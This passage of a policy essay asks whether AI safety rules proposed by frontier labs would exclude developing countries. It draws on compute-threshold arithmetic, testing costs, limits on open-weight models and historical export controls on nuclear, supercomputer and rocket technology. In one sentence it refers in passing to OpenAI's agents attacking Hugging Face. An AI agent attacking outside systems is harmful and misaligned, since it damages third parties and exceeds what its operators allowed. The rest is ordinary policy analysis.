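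The first two arguments are nearly the opposite of Amodei's, though the appeal to national interest resembles his case for chip controls. If these articles are representative, AI companies mostly gain influence by resisting rules, and a company that asks for binding tests is unusual. But the study counts what journalists reported, so it can't show how often a method succeeded, and it would miss lobbying that no reporter noticed.

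In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested the narrower idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. They collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 American government consultations about AI and used a language model to extract the sources each one cited. For comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, whereas the idea predicts that businesses would cite the most. Businesses were also no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work.

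Tran and colleagues conclude that companies probably don't capture AI regulation through public comments alone. They add that companies have large advantages in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. Trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited legal sources about three times as often as individual businesses did, so companies may leave the detailed arguments to the associations. The study doesn't measure whose comments changed a rule.

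Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who argues that a match between a rule and a group's preferences does not by itself establish capture. Someone would also have to show that the group caused the rule and that the public lost by it. By that standard, Karpf's complaint that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic is not enough to establish capture, and the other two conditions cannot be shown yet because Congress has not passed Amodei's plan.

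### What restraint has cost

Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026, though selected partners could use a preview from April. Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In November he announced both the six-week training delay and a pause in the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic could better detect misuse. He called the delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

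Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training or will see it begin. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where it warned investors that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors. Anthropic kept releasing products that earn money now, including two new models ten days before the listing. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

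The six-week delay came at a bad time for a company trying to protect its lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) recounts that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. A purely commercial strategist would have been reluctant to accept the delay. Still, the loss is small compared with an $81 billion share sale, and good publicity may have offset some of it.

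Meta's decision to delay an AI agent is stronger evidence of sincere safety concern than OpenAI's training pause, because Zuckerberg opposes an industry-wide slowdown and so wasn't trying to justify one.

### People with less to gain

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell have warned about extinction for years, and none of them runs an AI company that would gain from a rule against its competitors. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Russell, who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, recently wrote that perhaps governments would one day remember "that their voters prefer not to be dead", a line Ramos quotes. Academics can gain attention and research money from alarming claims, and they may also be wrong, but these warnings make it hard to argue that the companies invented the fear.

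Some people who want the strictest limits on AI regard the companies as opponents. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues for worldwide restraint on advanced AI and predicts that AI companies will lobby against it, perhaps using their own systems to sway public opinion. On 3 September, nine days before Amodei's essay, the lead sponsors of three American state laws on frontier AI called the recent incidents "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). Their statement doesn't read like a favour to the industry, since these lawmakers had written the rules that companies must follow.

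Employees have a more direct financial stake. By 28 July, 533 of the 1,134 people who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* worked at Anthropic, and many signatories probably own shares in their employers. Jacob Coxon's resignation is better evidence of a non-commercial motive, because he gave up his job and said that the industry was gambling with people's lives. Infobae compared his warning with Amodei's essay and found nearly the same diagnosis. The difference was that Amodei would not commit Anthropic to stopping alone.

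These people support the warning, but not necessarily Amodei's terms, such as the chip controls.

### Start-ups, China and developing countries

People who suspect the companies' motives often speak of "competitors" as if American start-ups, Chinese companies and developing countries were in the same position. The start-ups' complaint is about cost. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video tools company, argues in Freedom Bunker that rules suited to laboratories with large legal teams let incumbents set the terms and keep newcomers out. Amodei's November proposal exempts smaller companies, which answers the complaint until one of them grows large enough to be a serious competitor.

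Anthropic names China as the rival, and in *2028* describes it as the only country besides the United States with well-resourced laboratories pursuing frontier AI. The company hopes to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. Since September 2025 it has also refused to serve companies anywhere in the world controlled by owners based in China or other restricted places. It loses customers by doing this, but that is stronger evidence of how seriously it takes rivalry with China than of how seriously it takes extinction.

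Neither Amodei's three essays nor *2028* names a developing country other than China as a competitor. *2028* treats the Global South as a set of "lower cost markets" where Chinese suppliers might win. Anthropic wants Washington to promote exports of American AI to keep China out of those markets. A commercial motive would therefore give the company a reason to sell to Ghana rather than shut it out.

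Buying AI is still very different from developing it. In the future that Anthropic prefers, a few laboratories lead at the frontier and "all are based in the US", while American AI is the backbone of the world economy. This is close to what the confinement claim describes, although Anthropic presents it as a victory over Beijing. Anthropic also warns that Chinese data centres in the South would give China's leaders "significant influence over those markets", but an official in Jakarta could apply the same reasoning to American data centres.

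Measures against China can also hurt other countries. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Anthropic wants to stop this, and the host countries would lose some business if it succeeded. A factory in Ethiopia cannot use Claude if it is Chinese-owned. In 2025, one of Anthropic's advisers argued against a deal to send American AI technology to the Gulf states in return for investment, which is the nearest thing to a direct attempt at exclusion. But the Gulf monarchies are wealthy and authoritarian, so opposing the deal fits Amodei's stated fear of autocracies at least as well as it fits a wish to hold poor countries back.

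### Why sincerity settles so little

Amodei's theory of AI safety gives him little reason to separate duty from profit. He thinks a careful company can move the rest of the industry towards better practices, and in his November essay he writes that this works better "if you are the leading company". On that view, Anthropic's revenue and market share also help make AI safer. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field, and says Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension. Someone who holds this theory could propose a rule that happened to help Anthropic and sincerely believe it would protect everyone.

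Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator whom Albergotti quotes, accepts that Anthropic's staff are worried but thinks the company benefits from making the problem look manageable. He argues that others will feel free to build AI if a company this worried is still building it.

Competition gives sincere and cynical executives the same reason to want binding rules. An executive who slows down alone may lose customers to a company that takes more risks. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* recalls that Boeing hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died. In their July letter, the employees asked for a way to hold every company to the same rules at the same time, Fortune (2026) reported. Such rules would protect careful companies from reckless rivals, but they would also protect leading companies from challengers.

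The evidence therefore favours mixed motives over a pretext, at least at Anthropic, but this is of limited use to a government deciding how to respond, because motives don't determine whether the risks are real or whom the restrictions harm. OpenAI's agents would still have attacked Hugging Face even if a leaked email proved that Amodei had exaggerated to please investors. A quota that he had inspired would make it just as hard for a university in Dhaka to buy chips if he were entirely sincere.

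## Whom the proposed rules would bind

A safety rule can affect a developing country by binding developers there or by restricting foreign companies whose models people there use. People who think guardrails will confine frontier AI to the North mostly describe the burden on local developers. But most current proposals exempt those developers and would reach developing countries mainly through the models they import or download. Amodei made a similar point on X. He found it too simple to say that all regulation slows technology down and leads to regulatory capture, and wrote that the answer "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of" (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026).

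The European Union already has binding rules. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The United States has no comparable federal law. House members introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, but it had not had a hearing by September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senators were negotiating a separate bill that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Lau, Frame and colleagues still found it unclear what form AI legislation would take (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

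### Where the compute thresholds fall

Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* explains the two compute thresholds in EU law. A model that can do many kinds of task counts as general-purpose once its training takes 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and its developer must then document it and respect copyright. At 10<sup>25</sup> operations the law treats the model as a systemic risk, and the developer must also assess its dangers, let testers attack it, protect it from hackers and report serious incidents.

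The best-known American threshold, set by Biden's executive order, is higher, at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 uses the same number. In the framework that accompanied Amodei's June essay, Anthropic (2026) proposes a lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, but would apply it only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

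India's Sarvam AI, a leading developer in the South, is far below these thresholds. Training computation is roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens, the fragments of text a model learns from. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to predict each token and about four more to correct the model. Only active parameters count, because many large models use a small share of their parameters for each token.

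Sarvam's largest model has 105 billion parameters. If all of them were active and the model had trained on 10 trillion tokens, the total would be 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below both the 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> thresholds. The real total is much lower. The company's release post, Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, gives 12 trillion tokens, and its model page, Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B*, gives 10.3 billion active parameters:

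6 × 10.3 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 7.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations

This figure covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage. The model would reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations only if the later stages used more than 12 times as much computation as pre-training. Austria's regulator estimates that Meta's Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, roughly 50 times the pre-training figure.

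To cross the EU's systemic-risk threshold, Sarvam would need 13.5 times the computation it reported. With the same data, its model would need about 139 billion active parameters instead of 10.3 billion. If Sarvam increased parameters and data by the same factor, it would need 38 billion active parameters and 44 trillion tokens. Reaching 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 135 times the reported computation, or about 1.4 trillion active parameters with the same data.

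Sarvam may reach the lower of these two thresholds fairly soon. Kumari reports in *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* that it plans a trillion-parameter model. If about 98 billion of those parameters were active, the same share as in its current model, the new model would cross 10<sup>25</sup> after training on 17 trillion tokens. The model would then face the EU's stricter duties if Sarvam offered it in Europe. Under Anthropic's proposal, it would still be exempt unless Sarvam had become a very large business.

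Sarvam's models already exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup>. The larger one is at seven times the threshold and the 30-billion-parameter one is at twice the threshold. A developer in the South that wants European customers therefore already has some paperwork to do. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), open-source models can be exempt from some of the documentation, but their developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are not exempt from the systemic-risk rules.

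A fixed threshold also applies to more developers as computation gets cheaper. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the EU's figure reflects the technology of 2023, and that in April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so. A threshold that once applied to a few leading developers could thus apply to less advanced ones a few years later, even if their models were unremarkable by then.

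The Commission can change the threshold on its own. According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany have pressed it to raise the threshold to spare their own companies. Bengio and other experts also support a revision, and they want developers to be able to argue that a particular model does not belong in the systemic-risk category. An Indian company could write to the Commission too, but India is not in the EU and has much less influence there than France or Germany. This difference in influence is better evidence for the effect version of the suspicion than the current threshold, which hardly affects the South.

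The American proposals have mostly moved toward exempting small developers. In 2025, Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggested a revenue cutoff of around $100 million, and the company now proposes $500 million. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use $500 million, but according to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that this spares them. They may be right if large customers start asking every supplier for the documents that the law requires only from the biggest ones.

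### What testing would cost

Under Anthropic's framework, a covered developer would test its models for the four dangers in Amodei's plan and publish a safety framework. It would also publish a risk report at least every six months, describe each significantly more capable model when releasing it, and report critical incidents within 15 days. It would have to start hiring independent evaluators within six months of the law's passage. Much of this work costs about the same however many customers a company has.

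A rough calculation shows how much more heavily it would weigh on a latecomer. Suppose the work takes 20 people, each paid the $400,000 a year that Karpf saw Anthropic advertise for entry-level jobs, for a total of $8 million a year. Suppose training runs on Nvidia H100 chips that operate at 40 per cent of their peak speed and rent for $2 an hour each. The table compares the annual staff cost with the cost of a single training run at three sizes.

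| Training run | Operations | Chip-hours | Rent | $8 million of staff, compared with rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model | 7.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 0.5 million | $1 million | about 8 times as much |
| EU systemic-risk threshold | 10<sup>25</sup> | 6.9 million | $14 million | 58 per cent |
| SB 53 threshold | 10<sup>26</sup> | 69 million | $139 million | 6 per cent |

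These assumptions are crude, because salaries in Bengaluru are lower than in San Francisco and the rent excludes failed experiments, data and the engineers who build the model. But even if Indian staff cost a quarter as much, the team would still be twice as expensive as Sarvam's final training run. Gupta and Reddie are therefore right that the rules would burden small developers much more heavily, if they applied to such developers. A company at Anthropic's revenue cutoff would spend 1.6 per cent of its revenue on the same team.

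The exemption for smaller companies is therefore important, but it also means that a company with little revenue could build a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by distilling a stronger one, and nobody would have to test it. Anthropic expects that the computation needed to train dangerous models may fall, and suggests that a capability threshold may then make sense. The FRONTIER Act would also set duties according to what a system can do. Such a law would cover more of the dangerous models, but small developers might not know whether it applied to them until they had tested their models.

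Anthropic leaves open who could stop a release and lists several options. A government agency might impose fines, forbid further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict access to a model already in use. Legislators could require the agency to go to court first, or allow it to act only on specific violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. Such limits would make it harder for the US government to use a safety law as a trade weapon. They would protect foreign users only indirectly, since the right to challenge a decision belongs to the developer. A hospital in Accra that used Claude, for example, would have no part in an American court case over restricting it.

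Much of this system does not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, examined OpenAI's rival proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's, and concluded that policymakers would have to build most of what it needs to work, including the threshold definitions and the assessment bodies. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, wants the federal government to set minimum standards for the safety plans that companies write for themselves. Other governments therefore have time to ask for recognition of tests carried out in their own countries, but none of the American proposals promises it.

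### Evaluators inside the firms

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that much of Amodei's September plan resembles duties that have applied in the EU since August 2025, although Amodei does not mention Europe. European developers of systemic-risk models must already document adversarial tests and report serious incidents. The plan would go further by embedding outside evaluators in companies, with desks, badges, company laptops and nearly the same permissions as internal risk staff.

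A discussion draft that two members of the US House published in June would require companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire licensed auditors every six months. No developer in the South outside China is near that size. The auditors would have full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Breaking the rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day, which would soon ruin a small laboratory but be manageable for a company that earns billions.

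OpenAI's evaluator could not block a release, whereas under Anthropic's framework an evaluator's finding could lead the government to block one. Anthropic also wants evaluators to be free to publish most of their criticism. It suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random, so that companies cannot choose a lenient evaluator.

The rules on who can be an evaluator matter more to developing countries than the rules on who must host one. Anthropic would require evaluators with privileged access to protect that access according to how sensitive it is, which makes sense when the model might help someone build a biological weapon. But to qualify, an African safety institute would first need secure offices, computers, and specialists whom the companies also want to hire. Anthropic suggests paying for new evaluators with government money or a common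 industry fund. Its provisions don't exclude foreign evaluators, but they don't reserve a place for them either.

A company could not host evaluation teams from 190 countries, so most governments would have to rely on someone else's evaluators. The European Commission has a scientific panel of 60 experts to advise it. African or South-East Asian governments might get more from a joint team with a guaranteed place among the evaluators than from separate national institutes, particularly if its members tested models in languages that evaluators in London and San Francisco do not speak.

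### Limits on open-weight models

Limits on open-weight models may matter more to most developing countries than any rule on training. Few of these countries can train a large model from scratch, but many have people who can adapt one. For example, fine-tuning Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of Hausa medical text would take about 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations by the same formula, or 1/120,000 of the computation used in pre-training. On the assumptions above, it would use about four chip-hours, although a model of this size needs several chips at once.

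This only works if someone else has released a good model, and increasingly the developers releasing them are Chinese. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models accounted for about 61 per cent of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to different models. Alibaba's Qwen family had passed a billion downloads and was the basis of about 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face. These figures cover users everywhere, so they do not show how much any one country depends on Chinese models. In May, American government evaluators put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July, they judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, comparable to an American one from six months earlier. A developer in Dhaka who can download such a model has one fairly close to the frontier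 and does not need any company's continued permission to use it.

So far Washington has not restricted these models. In the summer, officials discussed sanctions on Chinese developers, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them, but backed down after protests from Silicon Valley, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. In August the White House told companies that its voluntary testing programme would not cover open-weight models, as The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported. By November officials were considering a much milder requirement that American companies disclose their use of Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026).

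Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies selling closed models would gain from tighter limits. According to The Decoder's summary, The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Amodei denied in his July post on Anthropic's website that the company had sought a ban. He thought a ban would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals. Both accounts could be accurate, since he did ask for action against distillation, which several Chinese developers of open-weight models are accused of.

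The possible limits would have very different effects on the South. If Washington only stopped American companies from using Qwen, a developer in Nairobi could still download it. Sanctions or a cloud ban would do more damage, because start-ups in many countries rent their computers from American companies. The most far-reaching limit would be a worldwide requirement to pass a safety test before release. Amodei wants this for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, but would exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities.

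A single test for both kinds of model would still be harder for open ones to pass. The maker of a closed model can monitor how people use it, block dangerous requests and fix mistakes later. Anthropic's framework would judge a model's risk with such safeguards in place. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its maker can do none of this, and a user may be able to train the safeguards away. An open model could therefore fail the test when a closed model with the same abilities passes. Developers who adapt open models would then lose access to it, while people who rent AI from Northern companies could carry on as before.

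This could happen even if the test were fair, because the risks do differ. Amodei worries particularly about biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a vaccine would take years to produce and distribute. A country with few laboratories and little vaccine production has good reason to share that worry. He also thinks researchers may find ways to make open models safer, for instance by training them in modules, which could allow more of them to pass.

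The burden would depend mostly on where regulators set the standard. If only the few most dangerous models failed it, a clinic that needed better Hausa translation would lose little, because a model can translate well without being able to help someone make a pathogen. If regulators held back every open model near the frontier, developers who adapt these models, and who are now six to eight months behind, would fall further behind.

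### What a slower pace does to the gap

Anthropic has said that a meaningful pause would need agreement among "multiple well-resourced labs" at the frontier, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). The labs would also have to agree on what would start and end the pause and who would oversee it. OpenAI wants an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports. Neither proposal specifies how many votes countries without such labs would have.

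A slowdown helps those who are behind if it applies only to the leaders. Suppose the leaders and a follower each gain one unit of capability a month, and the follower is 12 units, or 12 months, behind. If only the leaders halve their pace, the gap shrinks by half a unit a month and closes in two years. If the follower has to halve its pace too, the gap stays at 12 units but doubles in time, because the follower now needs 24 months to reach the leaders' current level.

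Few countries can match the leaders' pace, however. If a country starts 12 units behind and advances only 0.4 units a month, its gap grows to 26.4 units in two years without a slowdown, but only to 14.4 if the leaders halve their pace. Such a country would still be behind after a slowdown, but by much less than without one.

The follower might also slow down because the leaders do. Developers learn from rivals' published research and often distil stronger models, so slower progress at the frontier leaves them with less to copy. If the follower in the first example slowed by a quarter as a result, catching up would take four years instead of two.

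Limits on followers can reverse the result. Suppose again that the leaders go at half speed, but a shortage of chips holds the follower to a quarter of a unit a month. The gap grows from 12 units to 18 in two years, and the leaders can slow down without losing their lead. Amodei wants roughly this to happen to China, which is why he combines pacing with chip controls. It could also happen to a country that nobody means to hold back. In November the United States began requiring licences for chip exports to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore because it feared the chips would end up serving Chinese companies, according to Voice of America's *США обмежили віддалений доступ Росії та Китаю до передових чипів для суперінтелекту*.

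Pacing therefore entrenches a lead only if it also limits those who are behind. Because Amodei's November outline exempts smaller companies, an Indian developer could keep training at full speed. India's technology ministry told Business Standard that the country had no reason to pause because it was not at the frontier. Kumari writes that India could use a slowdown elsewhere to build up its computing power, models and security.

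An exemption for followers would have to end once an Indian or Brazilian company reached the frontier, because otherwise the agreement would fail to control the danger. The company would then be level with the leaders but unable to overtake them. Its government might still object if it had played no part in writing the limits, but that would be a different complaint from being kept out of frontier AI.

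### What already keeps most countries from the frontier

The effect of these rules depends on what would happen without them, and developing countries already face shortages that safety laws did not cause. In *The AI Race*, a South Centre paper, Uribe Terán (2025) warns that gaps in infrastructure, resources and technical capacity could leave these countries on the margins of AI. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, similarly said that computing power, talent, data and money were most lacking.

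India has far more computing power than most developing countries. By July 2026 its government had allocated 9.3 million hours of processor time and approved 237 projects under its public computing programme, according to Kumari. If all those hours were on H100 chips working at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would supply about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is only just enough to train one model above the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and reaching 10<sup>26</sup> would take more than seven times as much.

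The best-known international comparisons are a year or more old, but they all show AI resources concentrated in the United States. In 2025 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance in the world's large AI clusters, and China 15 per cent. The estimate was based on known clusters, which Epoch thought covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the global total, so secret or unreported ones could change the shares. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 put private investment in AI during 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. Those figures count money raised by private AI companies but not government programmes or what firms such as Google spend on their own data centres, so they understate total spending in both countries.

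Electricity is somewhat less concentrated. The International Energy Agency estimated that in 2024 the United States accounted for 45 per cent of the electricity used by data centres, China for 25 per cent and Europe for 15 per cent. All other countries, including rich ones such as Japan, accounted for the remaining 15 per cent. The estimate covers all data centres, many of which have little to do with AI. The think tank MacroPolo studied the distribution of talent using researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those it ranked in the top fifth, 42 per cent worked in the United States and 28 per cent in China. The study excludes engineers who build models but do not publish, and many of the researchers working in America grew up elsewhere.

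These shortages make one another worse. The best researchers have less reason to stay in a country without large computers, and investors are less likely to pay for computers where few people can use them. Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the Indian software company Zoho, thinks India should invest in basic research across many fields rather than try to match the tens of billions of dollars that others spend on frontier models.

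A developer can still do useful work well below the frontier. In Sarvam's own tests, its 105-billion-parameter model scored 88.3 per cent on a difficult mathematics exam, against 70.5 for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, but 45 per cent on software repairs, against Claude's 66.6. Sarvam also reports that its model did far better in Indian languages than the models it was compared with. The company used state-funded chips and less computation than any threshold for strict safety duties.

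Removing the safety rules would therefore do little to bring most developing countries to the frontier in the next few years. The thresholds and testing duties would start to affect a company like Sarvam if it grew more than tenfold and regulators had not updated them. Limits on chips and open weights could do harm much sooner by reducing the supply of things these countries already lack or get from abroad.

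## What earlier technology controls did to developing countries

People who suspect that AI safety rules will shut out poorer countries often argue from history, and many of their examples come from India. Over four decades, rich countries limited India's access to nuclear technology, fast computers and rocket engines, citing security each time. The wider history is more mixed than these examples. Most developing countries joined the nuclear treaty that India rejected as discriminatory. When governments banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, poorer countries won extra time to comply, money and a promise of technology.

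### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Any other country that joins must forgo nuclear weapons.

UNODA's text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* sets out the bargain in four articles. In Article I, the nuclear states promise not to give anyone nuclear weapons or help other countries make them. In Article II, the other members promise not to make or acquire them. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

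The promises in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are unequal because only some come with checks. Non-nuclear members must let international inspectors track the nuclear material in all their peaceful facilities. The treaty doesn't provide for inspection of the five recognized nuclear states' arsenals or set a deadline for disarmament, and any of the five can block an amendment.

India had proposed a non-discriminatory treaty in 1965 and refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. China had fought a war with India in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, and India could not get a guarantee of protection from any other country. India tested its own device in 1974 and five more in May 1998. Jaswant Singh (1998), an adviser to the prime minister, defended the later tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. He asked why deterrence should work for the West but not for India. He argued that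 much of the world either had nuclear weapons or was protected by an ally's, and that only Africa and southern Asia were left out. He called these unequal standards of security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid".

In his essay "Against Nuclear Apartheid", Jaswant Singh was angriest about 1995, when members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely after its first 25 years. He thought this made the inequality permanent, and wrote that the extension had been forced on the world. But the treaty left the decision to a majority of its members, most of them developing countries, and they adopted the extension without a vote. His remedy was also narrow. The essay's last section is headed "Join the Club", and an Indian bomb did nothing for the African countries he had described as unprotected. The South Asian magazine Himal rejected the apartheid argument at the time.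 It argued that India was safer than it had been ten years earlier and that it had abandoned its own view that nuclear deterrence was abhorrent.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Nine countries have them today, four more than in 1968, and South Africa dismantled its bombs before joining the treaty in 1991. Even Saxena and Singh, who compare AI rules to the treaty, concede in The New Indian Express that it limited proliferation. The treaty was not the only cause, since countries such as Japan and South Korea also had American protection.

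Most developing countries had good reasons to join. A government that could not afford a bomb gave up little by renouncing one, and in return its neighbours let in inspectors. Many members still resented the terms. In 1998 ministers of the 113-country Non-Aligned Movement called for talks on eliminating nuclear weapons within a fixed period. They were asking the five to keep their side of the bargain, which is a different complaint from India's.

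Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have also complained about access. The Iranian newspaper Iran Daily writes that countries pursuing peaceful nuclear technology have met with suspicion despite their right to it under Article IV. Iran's own experience is weak evidence for that complaint, because the country hid enrichment work from inspectors for years.

After India's 1974 nuclear test, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They later agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection, which excluded India. In 2008, after American lobbying, the group exempted India from this rule. India put its civilian reactors under inspection, kept its military ones closed and repeated its promise not to test again. It gained much of the access that Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers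 without giving up its weapons.

Saxena and Singh think India earned the waiver. A South African official might view it less favourably, because South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while India kept its own and still gained access to civilian nuclear trade. Exempting countries that successfully defy a control gives other capable countries a reason to defy it too.

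### A supercomputer under guard

In the late 1980s the United States let India buy one supercomputer from the American company Cray, for weather forecasting. The machine had limited power and remained under direct American guard until 1994, according to Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray* (1996).

A second sale, to the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, fell through. Auerbach (1993) recounts in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* that Cray built the $10 million machine, but American officials argued for two years about how to stop India from using it to design nuclear weapons and missiles. India gave up waiting in December 1992. By then the technology was 11 years old, and Cray could not find another buyer.

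The Americans had some reason to worry. Indian engineers had asked to use the weather computer for urgent calculations on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, and had been refused. Cray correctly cited the refusal as proof that the safeguards worked, but the request also showed that weapons designers wanted the machine.

India had meanwhile started building its own supercomputers. In 1988 it founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, which produced one called PARAM within three years. According to Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993), the work took 300 person-years and cost 370 million rupees, while an advanced Cray cost up to 300 million. The engineers linked as many as 256 small, widely available computers to work on a problem together. Auerbach reported that the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray meant for Bangalore and cost $350,000.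 India could also use it for nuclear research without anyone's permission.

Gary Milhollin, who ran a research group opposed to nuclear proliferation, thought this vindicated the policy, because the United States had no duty to sell India a better tool than India could make itself. But a Cray manager complained that the government had created a competitor.

The PARAM was a real achievement, but Indian accounts sometimes make it sound like a full replacement for a Cray. Its quoted speed was a theoretical maximum, and buyers had to adapt their own programs to reach it. An engineer who had left the Indian centre to work for Cray's owner said the PARAM had given inexact results on a weather program. Vijay Bhatkar, who ran the centre, disputed this. Neither was neutral, but in 1996 India's main nuclear research centre, which had also built a parallel computer, was planning to buy a Cray for its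 most demanding work. By then Bhatkar's centre had sold 30 PARAMs, only four of them abroad.

The United States loosened its controls as fast computers became common. In 1993 the Clinton administration raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 million to 2 billion theoretical operations a second. By 1995 the new threshold was close to useless, because anyone with enough skill could reach such speeds by linking ordinary processors. Compute thresholds for AI are going out of date in much the same way.

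The suspicion outlasted the restrictions. When Cray returned to the Indian market in 1996, Bhatkar said the Americans "don't want the supercomputer industry to develop here". But he had a rival product to protect, and Cray's wish for customers is enough to explain its return. C. K. Raju, who had worked at the centre, made a better argument, which did not depend on what the Americans intended in 1996. He feared that India would neglect its own machines once it could buy American ones, and that the United States might then again refuse to sell them.

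### The rocket engine

Communications satellites usually orbit about 36,000 kilometres up, and by 1982 Indian engineers had concluded that the cheapest way to launch their own was with a cryogenic engine, which burns hydrogen and oxygen cooled into liquids. Around 1987 the Indian Space Research Organisation estimated that developing one at home would take about 15 years, and that importing the technology would cut this to six. The Indian magazine Frontline gives the fullest account of what followed.

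In 1987 the United States and its six main allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement to restrict exports of rockets able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. India had no part in writing it. In January 1991 the Soviet space agency Glavkosmos agreed to supply India with two rocket stages, each with its engine, and the knowledge to make more, for 2.35 billion rupees. In May 1992 the United States banned trade with Glavkosmos and India's space agency for two years. The State Department's *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992) gives the aim as curbing "the dangerous proliferation of missile technology".

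Indian critics have always found this reason weak. The Wire points out that a cryogenic engine takes days to fuel and load, whereas an army needs missiles it can fire at short notice. India's long-range Agni missile, first tested in 1989, did not need such an engine. American officials had a better argument against the technology transfer, because learning to fit rocket stages together can help a country build long-range missiles. That argument applied more to the know-how than to the engines, and the eventual compromise also distinguished between the two.

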